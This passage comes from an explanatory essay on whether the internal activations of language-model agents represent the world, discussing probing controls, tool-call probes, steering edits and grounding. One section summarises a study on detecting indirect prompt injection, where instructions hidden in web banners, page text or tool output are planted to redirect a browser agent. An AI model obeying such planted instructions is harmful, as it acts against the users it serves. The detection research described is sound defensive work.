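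Controls can also understate what activations add. In the shoe example, subtracting the text classifier's 0.47 bits left 0.06, but the activations may add more than that, because the two classifiers may succeed on different runs. To account for this, Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing, in which they train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtract the first result from the second. If the errors of the two shoe classifiers were unrelated, a probe that combined them well would extract about 0.72 bits, about 0.24 more than the text classifier alone. In the language model RoBERTa, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information unavailable at the input layer lasted into much deeper layers than the usual subtraction had suggested.

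### The world and the data

These controls compare activations with text, but the question was whether the activations carry information about a shop. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in a way that separates the world from the data. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, the data are images from the robot's camera, and the world model is a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it.

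Their definition has five parts, which fit the shoe case as follows.

| Symbol | Role | Shoe case |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The shop, with its records and its policy |
| α | The observation function, from W to X | Whatever turns the shop's state into pages and then into a transcript |
| X | The input data | The transcript |
| Z | An internal state of the network | The activations at one layer, for all tokens of the transcript |
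| M | The simplified picture of the world | "Open" or "closed" |

The network's early layers compute a function f₁ from X to Z. Z contains a world model if there are two further functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The equation means that reading the answer from the activations with g gives the same result as checking with the shop. Both functions have to be simple. Typically, g is linear and φ is something a person could describe. Without this restriction, almost any network would qualify, because g could compute the answer itself. The equation only has to hold approximately, since networks rarely compute anything perfectly.

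Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function gets the same answer from X. If a text classifier did as well as the probe, the shoe pattern would be a world model but not a learned one. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social relations before any network has processed them. Floris Takens proved that a long enough series of single measurements of a changing system often contains enough information to reconstruct its full state. An agent's transcript is also a long series of partial views, so it could reveal more about a shop than any one page does.

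A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the network's output. If the agent presses "refund" exactly when the refund window is open, we can tell from the click whether the window is open, so finding the same information in the activations just before the click is unsurprising. Runs in which the window is open but the customer wants an exchange would also help here, because the absence of a "refund" click would no longer imply that the window is closed.

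The definition covers representations of how things are, and the authors leave the effects of actions to future work. This is a gap for agents, whose purpose is to change things. But separating W from X is useful because software often hides its state from the agents that use it. *StateAct* (2026), which proposes giving agents direct access to program state, points out that a spreadsheet cell showing a total may contain a formula or a typed number. The two can look identical in a screenshot, in which case no processing of the screenshot can tell them apart.

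The activations also carry information about the shop only to the extent that the transcript does. If the shop closes the return window early but leaves the old page up, and α still produces the same transcript, the activations will be the same too, and no probe can detect the change.

### A probe just before the tool call

Researchers have applied these methods to agents mainly in tool-selection tests and in grid worlds, which are small simulated mazes. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* studies tool selection in two models with public weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded tool-use conversations from an NVIDIA dataset. The researchers cut each conversation off before a decision, so the probe's input never includes what the model writes next. One probe predicts whether the correct next step is a tool call. Another predicts the risk of the call on a scale based largely on keywords,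 where looking something up is low risk, writing a file is medium, and sending an email or changing a password is high.

The researchers average the activations over the last 32 tokens, at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. They pass these averages through sparse autoencoders and train linear probes on the resulting features. On conversations held back from training, the tool-need probe is right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Both are well above chance, since about half of the steps need a tool. Still, 75.3% accuracy corresponds to only about 0.19 bits of information. Probes on the raw activations reach 81.8% and 81.0%, or about 0.32 bits for GPT-OSS, so the autoencoders evidently discard some relevant information. The researchers prefer the autoencoder features anyway, because people can inspect them.

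The risk probe's accuracy is higher, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. This is only slightly better than always guessing "low", which would be right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time because most calls are low risk. The probe does find 49 of the 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS, so it carries some information that its accuracy barely shows.

A similar problem affects the test on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Without retraining, the tool-need probe agrees with the correct labels 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. Based on the models' reported error rates, roughly 88% of the steps in this benchmark need a tool, so always predicting "tool needed" would do about as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe.

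*Beyond the Black Box* reports no baseline trained on the text alone and no control task, so it leaves the transcript problem open. For Gemma, the features that best predict risk concern usernames, passwords and logging in. Searching the transcript for those words might predict risk just as well. In one financial conversation, the tool-need probe gives a probability of 0.88 when the user asks for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 at the next step. A rule that checks whether the user has just asked for something new might show the same drop.

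On these tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75% of these failures, which makes it promising as a warning system. It flagged about 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so it does no worse when the model is about to skip the call. The probe therefore seems to track what the task requires more than what the model has decided to do, and the transcript is an obvious source of information about what the task requires.

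The researchers also removed the highest-ranked features at ten steps for each model. Removing ten features reversed the probe's answer at four of the ten steps for GPT-OSS, but removing 200 reversed it at only one step for Gemma. The researchers changed only the probe's input, so the model's computation stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that these results show what the probe depends on, but not whether the same features control the tool call.

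### Probing a browser agent

A browser agent processes images and page code as well as conversation. In the most informative study of such an agent's activations, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tried to detect indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or a tool's output. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes text and images, and 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks. They replayed the recordings, giving the model the correct history at every step, so the agent never acted on a live site.

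In each recording, they planted an attack at one step, either as a banner on the screenshot, a line in a text description of the page, or a line in a tool's output. They then tested whether a linear probe could separate attacked steps from clean ones in 20 recordings it hadn't been trained on. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random attacked step a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUC was 0.998 for banners.

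To test whether the model represents the banners as malicious, Li and colleagues replaced the banners' wording but kept their position, font and colour. They then scored the new banners with the same probe.

| Banner | Against clean steps | Against malicious banners |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
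| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish malicious banners from gibberish. It mostly detected that there was a banner with writing on it. It may have been somewhat sensitive to meaning, since it scored the malicious banner higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of matched pairs. But there were only five harmless instructions, and these may have differed from the attacks in other ways.

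The probe did worse with attacks in text, scoring 0.705 for page descriptions and 0.771 for tool output. A classifier given only four numbers about each step, including how much length the attack had added to the input, scored 1.000, because the added length was zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. That number is usable only in an experiment with matched pairs, but the result shows that a classifier can succeed on this comparison without detecting malice. A probe trained on both kinds of text attack scored only 0.512 on banners, so there is no sign that it had found a general representation of malicious instructions.

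The study is small and covers one model in detail, but it gives good reason to distrust a high score from a probe on a browser agent when researchers haven't varied the page's wording and appearance separately from its meaning. For the return window, they would need pages that show an open window in different words, colours and layouts, and pages where the same words and colours mean something else.

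Other recent work tests browser agents by their answers. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 configurations of vision-language models how clicks change a page, such as which of several screens would come next. The best scored only 60.4 on the benchmark's own scale. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) uses 735 test items, many with conflicting evidence, to test whether an agent judges the current state from the pixels, the page's underlying structure or prior expectations. Neither result shows what the activations contain, but researchers could combine such conflicts with a probe by having the screenshot show an open window while the page code lists it as closed.

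### Why information is not enough

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that a network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above chance.

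They then tried an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it in the network's internal state well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. Language models are much larger than the networks in these experiments, so an agent's activations probably contain a lot of information that the agent never uses.

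Information also doesn't determine what a state is about, since the shoe pattern carries information about everything it correlates with. Suppose the pattern tracks the notice on the page perfectly and the notice is right in 95% of runs. The pattern then carries one bit about the notice and about 0.71 bits about the window, so choosing whichever correlate it carries the most information about would make it a representation of the notice.

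But the rule applies to every link in the causal chain. The window affects the notice, the notice affects the transcript, and the transcript affects the early layers, which produce the pattern. If each link affects the pattern only through the next, then by the data-processing inequality, the pattern carries at least as much information about a nearer link as about a more distant one. No other link would rank above the early layers, and the rule would imply that every pattern in the model represents the activations just before it.

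## Use: whether the decoded state drives the action

A network can carry information that it never uses, so even an excellent probe on the shoe pattern would not show whether the pattern affects which button the agent presses. The philosopher Harding addressed this in 2023 with a use criterion, which requires the system to use the information its activations carry about a property to perform some task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, starts from similar ideas and proposes four conditions, applied below to the shoe pattern.

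- Information: the pattern carries mutual information about the return window.
- Exploitability: the agent can make its behaviour towards the window depend on the pattern, in a way that fits the pattern's content.
- Behaviour: exploiting this information enables the agent to deal with the window robustly, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset what it does.
- Role: the pattern is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

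Yetman claims that a state meeting all four conditions is a representation, but leaves open whether every representation must meet them. In one of Yetman's examples, someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk isn't using it as a map, although it still carries information about the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing its owner does depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

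An agent can use an internal state and still act wrongly. An agent that pressed "exchange" whenever the pattern was "open" and "refund" whenever it was "closed" would fail every customer, even though it used the pattern every time. Bad choices are therefore poor evidence that a state is unused.

Good choices are also poor evidence that an agent is using a state. In another of Yetman's examples, a driver finds her way from her office to her children's school for the first time. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every route, or turned right at every junction and been lucky. An agent that always pressed "refund" would likewise do well as long as most return windows were open.

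Researchers have to change the state to test whether it drives the action. The resulting change in behaviour also has to match what the state is thought to represent. If a state represents parts of speech, damaging it should make the model worse at handling parts of speech. If the model only gets worse at telling dogs from horses, the state has a causal role but not the one researchers attributed to it.

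Harding's criterion always concerns a particular task. Yetman objects that this explains too little, since someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from any point in the city to any other. This objection suggests a demanding test for the shoe pattern. If the pattern is about the return window, switching it should change both the button the agent presses and the agent's answer when the customer asks whether she can still send the shoes back.

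### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind used the board game Othello. As Yetman recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", with no rules or picture of the board. The model learned to continue these lists with legal moves more than 99.9% of the time. Since a move's legality depends on where the pieces are, the researchers wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board.

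Only their non-linear probes could recover the contents of each square. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", and found that a linear probe was enough. They also added a vector to the activations at each layer to flip a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The input list of moves stayed the same, but the model's predictions changed to moves that fitted the edited board.

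This is good evidence of use because editing the model's representation of the board changed its moves, and the researchers could work out in advance from the rules of Othello which moves should become more likely. They also found that late in a game the model's move is often determined before it has computed the board. Yetman's explanation is that by then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model hardly needs the board to choose one. A state can evidently drive behaviour during only part of a task.

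### Switching from one tool to another

In agents, the most direct evidence comes from the choice between tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tests 12 models from three families. For each tool, the researchers take two or three requests that call for it and average the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The prompt already ends with the opening of a tool call, so the next thing the model writes is the name of a tool. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they compute the difference between the two averages and add a multiple of it to the current activations:

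d = h̄_b − h̄_a

h ← h + αd

Here h̄_a and h̄_b are the averages, h is the activation vector at the last token of the new prompt, and α sets the strength of the edit, usually 0.7. The researchers make the edit once and let the model write the rest of the call normally.

They tried this on 15 invented tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs. In the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, the edit produced a call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without the edit, these models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. In three models, the researchers also tried random vectors of the same length, which worked in at most three of the 210 pairs.

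A conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gives higher figures, 77–100% overall and 93–100% for the larger models. The scoring rule probably explains most of the difference. In the lower figures, a switch counts only if the model writes the tool's full name. If the first token is enough to count as a switch, the larger models succeed in 81–100% of pairs.

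The first token matters because the researchers made these edits at the last layer, where a change affects only the next token. The model then generates the rest of the name without the edit. When the researchers push a model from `get_weather` towards `get_news`, it writes "get", which begins both names, and then finishes with "weather".

This suggests that the edit might only make a certain word more likely and reveal nothing about how the model chooses. To check, the researchers built a second vector from the model's output weights, the numbers that turn its last activation vector into a score for each possible token. This vector only raises the score of the target tool's name. At the last layer, it worked at least as well as the difference between averages. But in the middle layers of the three models they studied most closely, the difference between averages worked better. Where its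 advantage was largest, it kept 92–100% of its successes after the researchers removed the parts that directly raised any tool name's score. The conference abstract attributed nearly all of the causal effect to the direction of the target's first token, which now seems right only for the last layer.

So a state in the middle layers does affect which tool the model names, but it is harder to tell what that state represents. A separate text encoder, given only the user's request, identified the right tool about as well as the activations did, so the averages may partly reflect the topic of the request. To test this, the researchers used a set of airline tools that all share a topic, and they could still switch the tool in 52% of the pairs they tried in one model and 44% in another. But the method never separated `send_email` from `send_message`. With another list, of three tools in each of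 five fields, it usually moved the call to the right field but to the right tool only about a third of the time.

The edited calls often made sense as a whole. When the researchers pushed the request "What is Apple stock price?" from a stock tool to a search tool, the model searched for "Apple stock price". When they pushed "Translate hello to French" towards a music player, it asked for a song called "hello". But models adapt in much the same way if someone writes the new tool's name into the call, so arguments that fit the new tool don't show that the edit did more than change the name.

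In the shoe case, the corresponding edit would add the difference between typical "refund" and typical "exchange" activations. This might well change which button the agent presses, but it would do so by changing a state that directs the agent's action. The state that was supposed to describe the shop's policy might play no part. The study also did not test steering inside an agent's loop. In a different experiment, on 20 multi-step airline tasks, the researchers replaced the models' own tool calls with the ones that their activations seemed to favour. Success rates changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, so choosing tools from the activations was often worse than letting the model choose.

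### Needing a tool and calling one

The decision whether to call a tool offers a better chance to tell whether an internal state describes the situation or directs the action. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) count a tool as necessary for a model if the model gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it, so a small model can need a calculator where a larger one doesn't. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and on 817 factual questions with a search tool.

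The models often made calls they didn't need or skipped ones they did. This mismatch was between 26.5% and 54.0% on arithmetic and between 30.8% and 41.8% on factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone, whereas Llama-3.2-3B skipped it for 1,559 problems that it couldn't. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator less often when it needed it (about 25% of problems) than when it didn't (31%).

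Cheng and colleagues then trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but on factual questions the need was much harder to decode than the call. The researchers also measured the angle between the two probes' directions, where a probe's direction is the one in which activations must move to change its answer from "no" to "yes". In some models the directions were partly aligned at earlier tokens and middle layers. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model writes its answer, they were nearly at right angles. This was also true of a model with 70 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 a right angle, the cosine at its final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

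Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the need for a tool but fail to act on it, which they call a knowing-doing gap. They traced individual questions through the two probes in two of the models, and in the largest group of errors the need probe was right but the model did the opposite.

The angle is weaker evidence for such a gap than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. If a model's calls have little to do with its needs, as with Llama-3.2-3B and the calculator, we would expect probes trained to predict the two to point in unrelated directions. To that extent, the angle reflects the behavioural result but doesn't explain it. One state can also influence the other even when their probes are at right angles, because an earlier layer can represent the need in one direction and a later layer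 can use it to write the decision in another.

It is also doubtful whether the need probe detects anything like knowledge. The researchers trained it on the models' actual failures, which on arithmetic depend heavily on how long and complicated the expression is. A probe that detected the expression's length would predict many failures even if the model had not assessed its own abilities. When the researchers asked the models whether they needed a tool, the answers had little relation to whether they actually needed one. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every factual question. This is evidence against calling the decoded state knowledge, though it isn't decisive, because models don't always report their internal states accurately.

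Cheng and colleagues intervened on the call probe but not on the need probe. Moving activations along the call probe's direction corrected between 94.5% and 100% of the wrong decisions in seven of eight combinations of model, dataset and type of error, and 66.2% in the eighth. They explain that they left out the need probe because only the call is observable, and no output faithfully shows what the model internally takes its needs to be. But the use criterion doesn't require such an output. The test is whether pushing the model towards "tool needed" makes it call the tool more often. If it did, the model would be using the decoded need, if only weakly. If it didn't, the claim of a gap would have causal support.

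The researchers used the need probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when the probe predicted that one was needed and blocking it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4%. The probe is therefore a good controller, but it is the researchers' software that uses the decoded information, and the model itself may not use it.

### Belief, value and regret

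When an agent's calls don't match its needs, it may be failing to act on what it represents, or it may be uncertain or have the wrong goal. Comparing needs with calls treats every mismatch as the first of these. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the three causes using decision theory.

Let q(s) be the probability that the agent gives to each possible state s of its environment, and let V(s,a) be the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. If the agent chooses a, its expected regret Δ is how much value it can expect to lose compared with an agent that always knew the true state and acted on it:

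Δ = E[max V(s,a′)] − E[V(s,a)]

E is the average over states, weighted by q, and the maximum is over all available actions a′. Okcu and colleagues split this into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = max E[V(s,a′)] − E[V(s,a)]

I = E[max V(s,a′)] − max E[V(s,a′)]

R is the belief-action gap. It measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best action given what the agent believes. I is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before it chose. (R and I here have nothing to do with the activations R and the mutual information I of the previous section.)

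To illustrate the split with the shoe case, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the window being open. A refund is worth 10 if the window is open and nothing if it is closed, while an exchange is worth 6 either way.

| | Open (0.7) | Closed (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Exchange | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best action in each state | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

The best single choice is to press "refund", which has an expected value of 7. If the agent instead presses "exchange", which has an expected value of 6, its regret from failing to act on its belief is R = 7 − 6 = 1. An agent that could check with the shop first would get 8.8 on average, so the regret from uncertainty is I = 8.8 − 7 = 1.8. The total regret is Δ = R + I = 2.8. If the agent had pressed "refund", R would have been zero, and the remaining regret of 1.8 would have come entirely from uncertainty.

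### What happened in the grid world

Okcu and colleagues applied this to GPT-OSS 20B as it moved around a small maze. The goal was behind a locked door, and the agent had to pick up a key first. At every step, the model received the whole maze as text, wrote some reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. It had no record of earlier steps, but the text contained everything it needed. The researchers collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

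To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what an agent seems to prefer from its choices. They made these estimates just before the model began to reason, when they forced it to answer immediately, and again just after it finished reasoning.

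| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the belief-action gap fell by more than 40%, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states that the probes had not been trained on, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 100% to 88.6% for the door. The probe placed the agent within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

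Under their decomposition, some of the fall in R in the maze may come from less certain probe readings rather than from better use of the beliefs. In the shoe example, an agent that presses "exchange" has a belief-action gap, R, of 1 when it gives the open window a probability of 0.7. If the probability drops to 0.6, both buttons have an expected value of 6. The agent still presses "exchange", but now R = 0, I = 2.4 and Δ = 2.4. The gap has closed only because the belief became less certain, yet each number has moved in the same direction as it did in the maze.

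The blurring itself may also come simply from where the researchers read the activations after the model had reasoned. They used the last three tokens of the reasoning, which might be about anything the model has just written. The maze is still in the transcript, so the model can retrieve its details through attention when it needs them.

The estimated values are another weak point. The model of the agent's preferences predicted only 29.2% of its choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, in situations it hadn't been fitted to. Random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. The large gap before reasoning therefore depends on estimated preferences that predict the agent's choices only slightly better than chance.

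More direct evidence of a gap comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same maze, it correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

They also tracked which move the model preferred by stopping its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through, after changing six times on average. Of 682 changes of preference, only 14 came with a switch between right and wrong in at least one of the model's six reports about the maze. This might mean that beliefs have little to do with the changes, but the reports covered only the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. Choosing a move also requires a route, which the model could revise without learning anything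 new about these six facts.

### Changing the reasoning and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then intervened in two ways. First, they changed the text by combining the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze.

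A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers added a claim that, after a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

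The second kind of intervention edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random vector of the same length. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another run never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations in this window at one layer produced it in at most 20.8% of cases.

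Text can affect the model's choice only through activations, so it would be wrong to conclude that the text drives the agent and the activations don't. Rewriting the text changes many activations in a consistent way, while editing activations directly changes only a few and leaves the old reasoning in the transcript. After an edit to the last 12 tokens, the model can still attend to hundreds of earlier ones that favour the original move.

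However, the written text itself also seems important in driving the action. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they made models write down whether they needed a tool before answering. On arithmetic, the models' later calls contradicted what they had written in only 2% to 20% of cases. In agents that reason in words, a decision may depend less on a lasting pattern in the activations than on a sentence the model has written and then takes as input.

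What the failed edits show is also limited because the researchers didn't edit the decoded beliefs about the key, the door or the position. They chose this window because they could decode from it how settled the model's decision was. They say their results don't show that the information is causally unused.

The three agent studies all edit states that lie close to the action. One steers the choice of tool, another steers the decision to call a tool, and the third tries to steer a move. None edits a decoded state that is supposed to describe the situation, such as the need for a calculator or the agent's position, to test whether the action changes accordingly. Nanda and colleagues did this for squares on a board. For agents, these studies therefore give good causal evidence of states that direct actions, but mainly correlational evidence of states that describe the world.

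### Limits of interventions

An edit that changes the model's behavior may still reveal little about how the model normally works, because adding a vector may produce activations that no ordinary transcript would cause. In one of Yetman's examples, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and even claimed to be the bridge. Yetman thinks that features like this one appear to meet all four conditions. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

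Random vectors of the same length are a partial safeguard. In the tool-choice study they almost never produced the target call, which suggests that disturbance alone didn't cause the switches. Counting only changes towards the intended action also helps, because breaking the model can otherwise look as effective as editing a representation. When Okcu and colleagues skipped part of the computation at one layer, which has no intended effect on the choice of move, the move changed in up to 29.2% of cases. Replacing the whole window changed the move to any other move in only 25% of cases.

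Copying activations from a real run is safer than adding a vector, because the model produced them under normal conditions. But the copied activations may still be an abnormal combination with the rest of the new run. If researchers copy the "closed" pattern into a run where the window is open according to the transcript, the agent has conflicting information, and its choice may depend on how it resolves such conflicts.

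A failed edit is harder to interpret, because something else in the network may be enough to produce the same action. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either was enough to burn the house down, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Neural networks often contain this kind of redundancy, and an agent's transcript adds more. Researchers could erase the shoe pattern at step 7 and see no change in the action, because later layers recover the state of the return window from the tokens of the returns page. To rule this out, they would have to block that route too, for instance by editing the page's tokens in the same run.

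The edit may also have targeted the wrong direction. Before Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares in Othello as "mine" and "yours", a researcher who looked for a linear direction for "black" would have found nothing useful to edit. Similarly, a direction that separates open windows from closed ones in a probe's training data may not be the one that later layers respond to. Okcu and colleagues had no direction known to steer GPT-OSS 20B, so they couldn't check whether their method would have worked with a better target.

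One activation pattern can also carry information about several properties. Switching the shoe pattern might change what the agent's activations indicate about the colour of the notice or the age of the order, and one of those changes might affect the button press. To control for this, Harding suggests that researchers edit the information about one property, then run probes for other properties and check that their outputs have stayed roughly the same. If those outputs change too, researchers can't tell from the edit which information affected the button press.

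Finally, researchers can guarantee a causal match if nothing limits how they decide which part of the activations counts as the pattern. They could define a variable called "window open" by running the rest of the model on the activations at step 7 and recording whether it presses "refund". This variable is a very complicated function of the activations. By definition, any edit that switches it from "open" to "closed" also makes the model press something other than "refund". The experiment would appear to confirm that a representation of the window drives the agent, even in a model that had never processed any text about returns.

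Simple mappings, such as linear ones, make this kind of cheating much harder, although a linear direction fitted to the button presses would have the same fault on a smaller scale. A better precaution is to find the pattern in one task and test it in another. For example, researchers could identify the direction in runs where the customer only asks whether she can still return her shoes. If the same direction then switched the agent between "refund" and "exchange", the result could not be due to how the direction was defined, because the definition used no information about the buttons.

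## Function: whether the content is about text or about the world

Suppose an edit of this kind shows that a single direction in the activations controls both the agent's answer about returns and its choice of button. The edit still wouldn't show whether the direction is about the shop's policy, the notice on the returns page or the code that displays the notice. In ordinary runs these all change together, so the edit would have the same effect whichever one the direction was about.

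Rowlands's teleological constraint offers a way to decide whether a state's content is about text or about the world, because what a state is supposed to track depends on why the state is there. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Frogs snap at small black flying things. The habit lasted because these things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, and not because they were small and black. So a frog that catches something black and inedible has failed, even though it did what it always does.

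Shea thinks a behaviour can acquire conditions of success from natural selection, from learning by feedback, or from helping an individual system persist. An agent's training looks most like learning by feedback.

### How training could give a state a function

During training, software runs the model on an example, scores the result, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Suppose some weights produce the shoe pattern and others use it to choose a button. If choosing buttons this way improves the score, training tends to preserve and strengthen both sets of weights. The finished model contains the pattern partly because of what the pattern did during training.

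Not every pattern has a history like this. Networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences still carried information about tense, which could not have helped them. The shoe pattern might also be a by-product. Experiments on the finished model can't rule this out, because they show what the pattern does now but not why it is there. Researchers would need copies of the model from different points in training. If the pattern grew stronger as the agent got better at returns, and if blocking it in those copies made them worse at returns, training probably kept the pattern for its effects.

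Even with this evidence, the function of these internal states could be to track words. A language model learns mostly from text, so it isn't obvious how its training could select for anything else.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about anything beyond language, apart from the meaning that people read into them. Stevan Harnad raised an earlier version of the problem about AI systems that worked with symbols. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every word is defined only by other Chinese words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts answering them. It might send sensible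 replies about coconuts without ever having encountered one.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things.

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to representations of perception and movement, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of kicking.
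- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a common understanding of what they have said.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, such as a medical database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the vector grounding problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind. This matters for browser agents, which can look grounded because they take in screenshots and consult databases.

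Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about the senses by imagining an implant that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would connect words to sights, sounds and movements extremely well. But like a language model, it would only be learning to continue records of other people's interactions with the world.

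The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the causal relation because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others. An agent using a shop's website has a more direct causal relation to the shop, because the shop's server generates the page in the agent's transcript.

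The requirement of a function is harder to meet. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that a causal link inherited from human language may not be enough unless learning or selection has also supplied functions that involve the world. Whether training has supplied such functions depends on what it rewarded, which differs between stages.

### Next-token prediction

Developers first train the model to predict text. At each position in a document, software calculates a loss

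ℓ = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers this loss, and nothing but tokens enters into it. Williams brings out the consequence with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland. As a prediction of what people write, its answer is as good as ever, and more training on their text would not correct it.

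This stage therefore selects for probable text, although a model may track the world in order to produce it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it can serve by doing so. Othello-GPT only had to continue lists of moves, but tracking the board was a good way to do this, so they tentatively suggest that training may have given some of its states the function of representing the board. They suggest this mainly for games and other domains with strict rules.

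Return policies are less regular than Othello. A model could learn from thousands of web pages that "refund" tends to follow "within 30 days" without tracking any shop's policy.

### Tuning on human preferences

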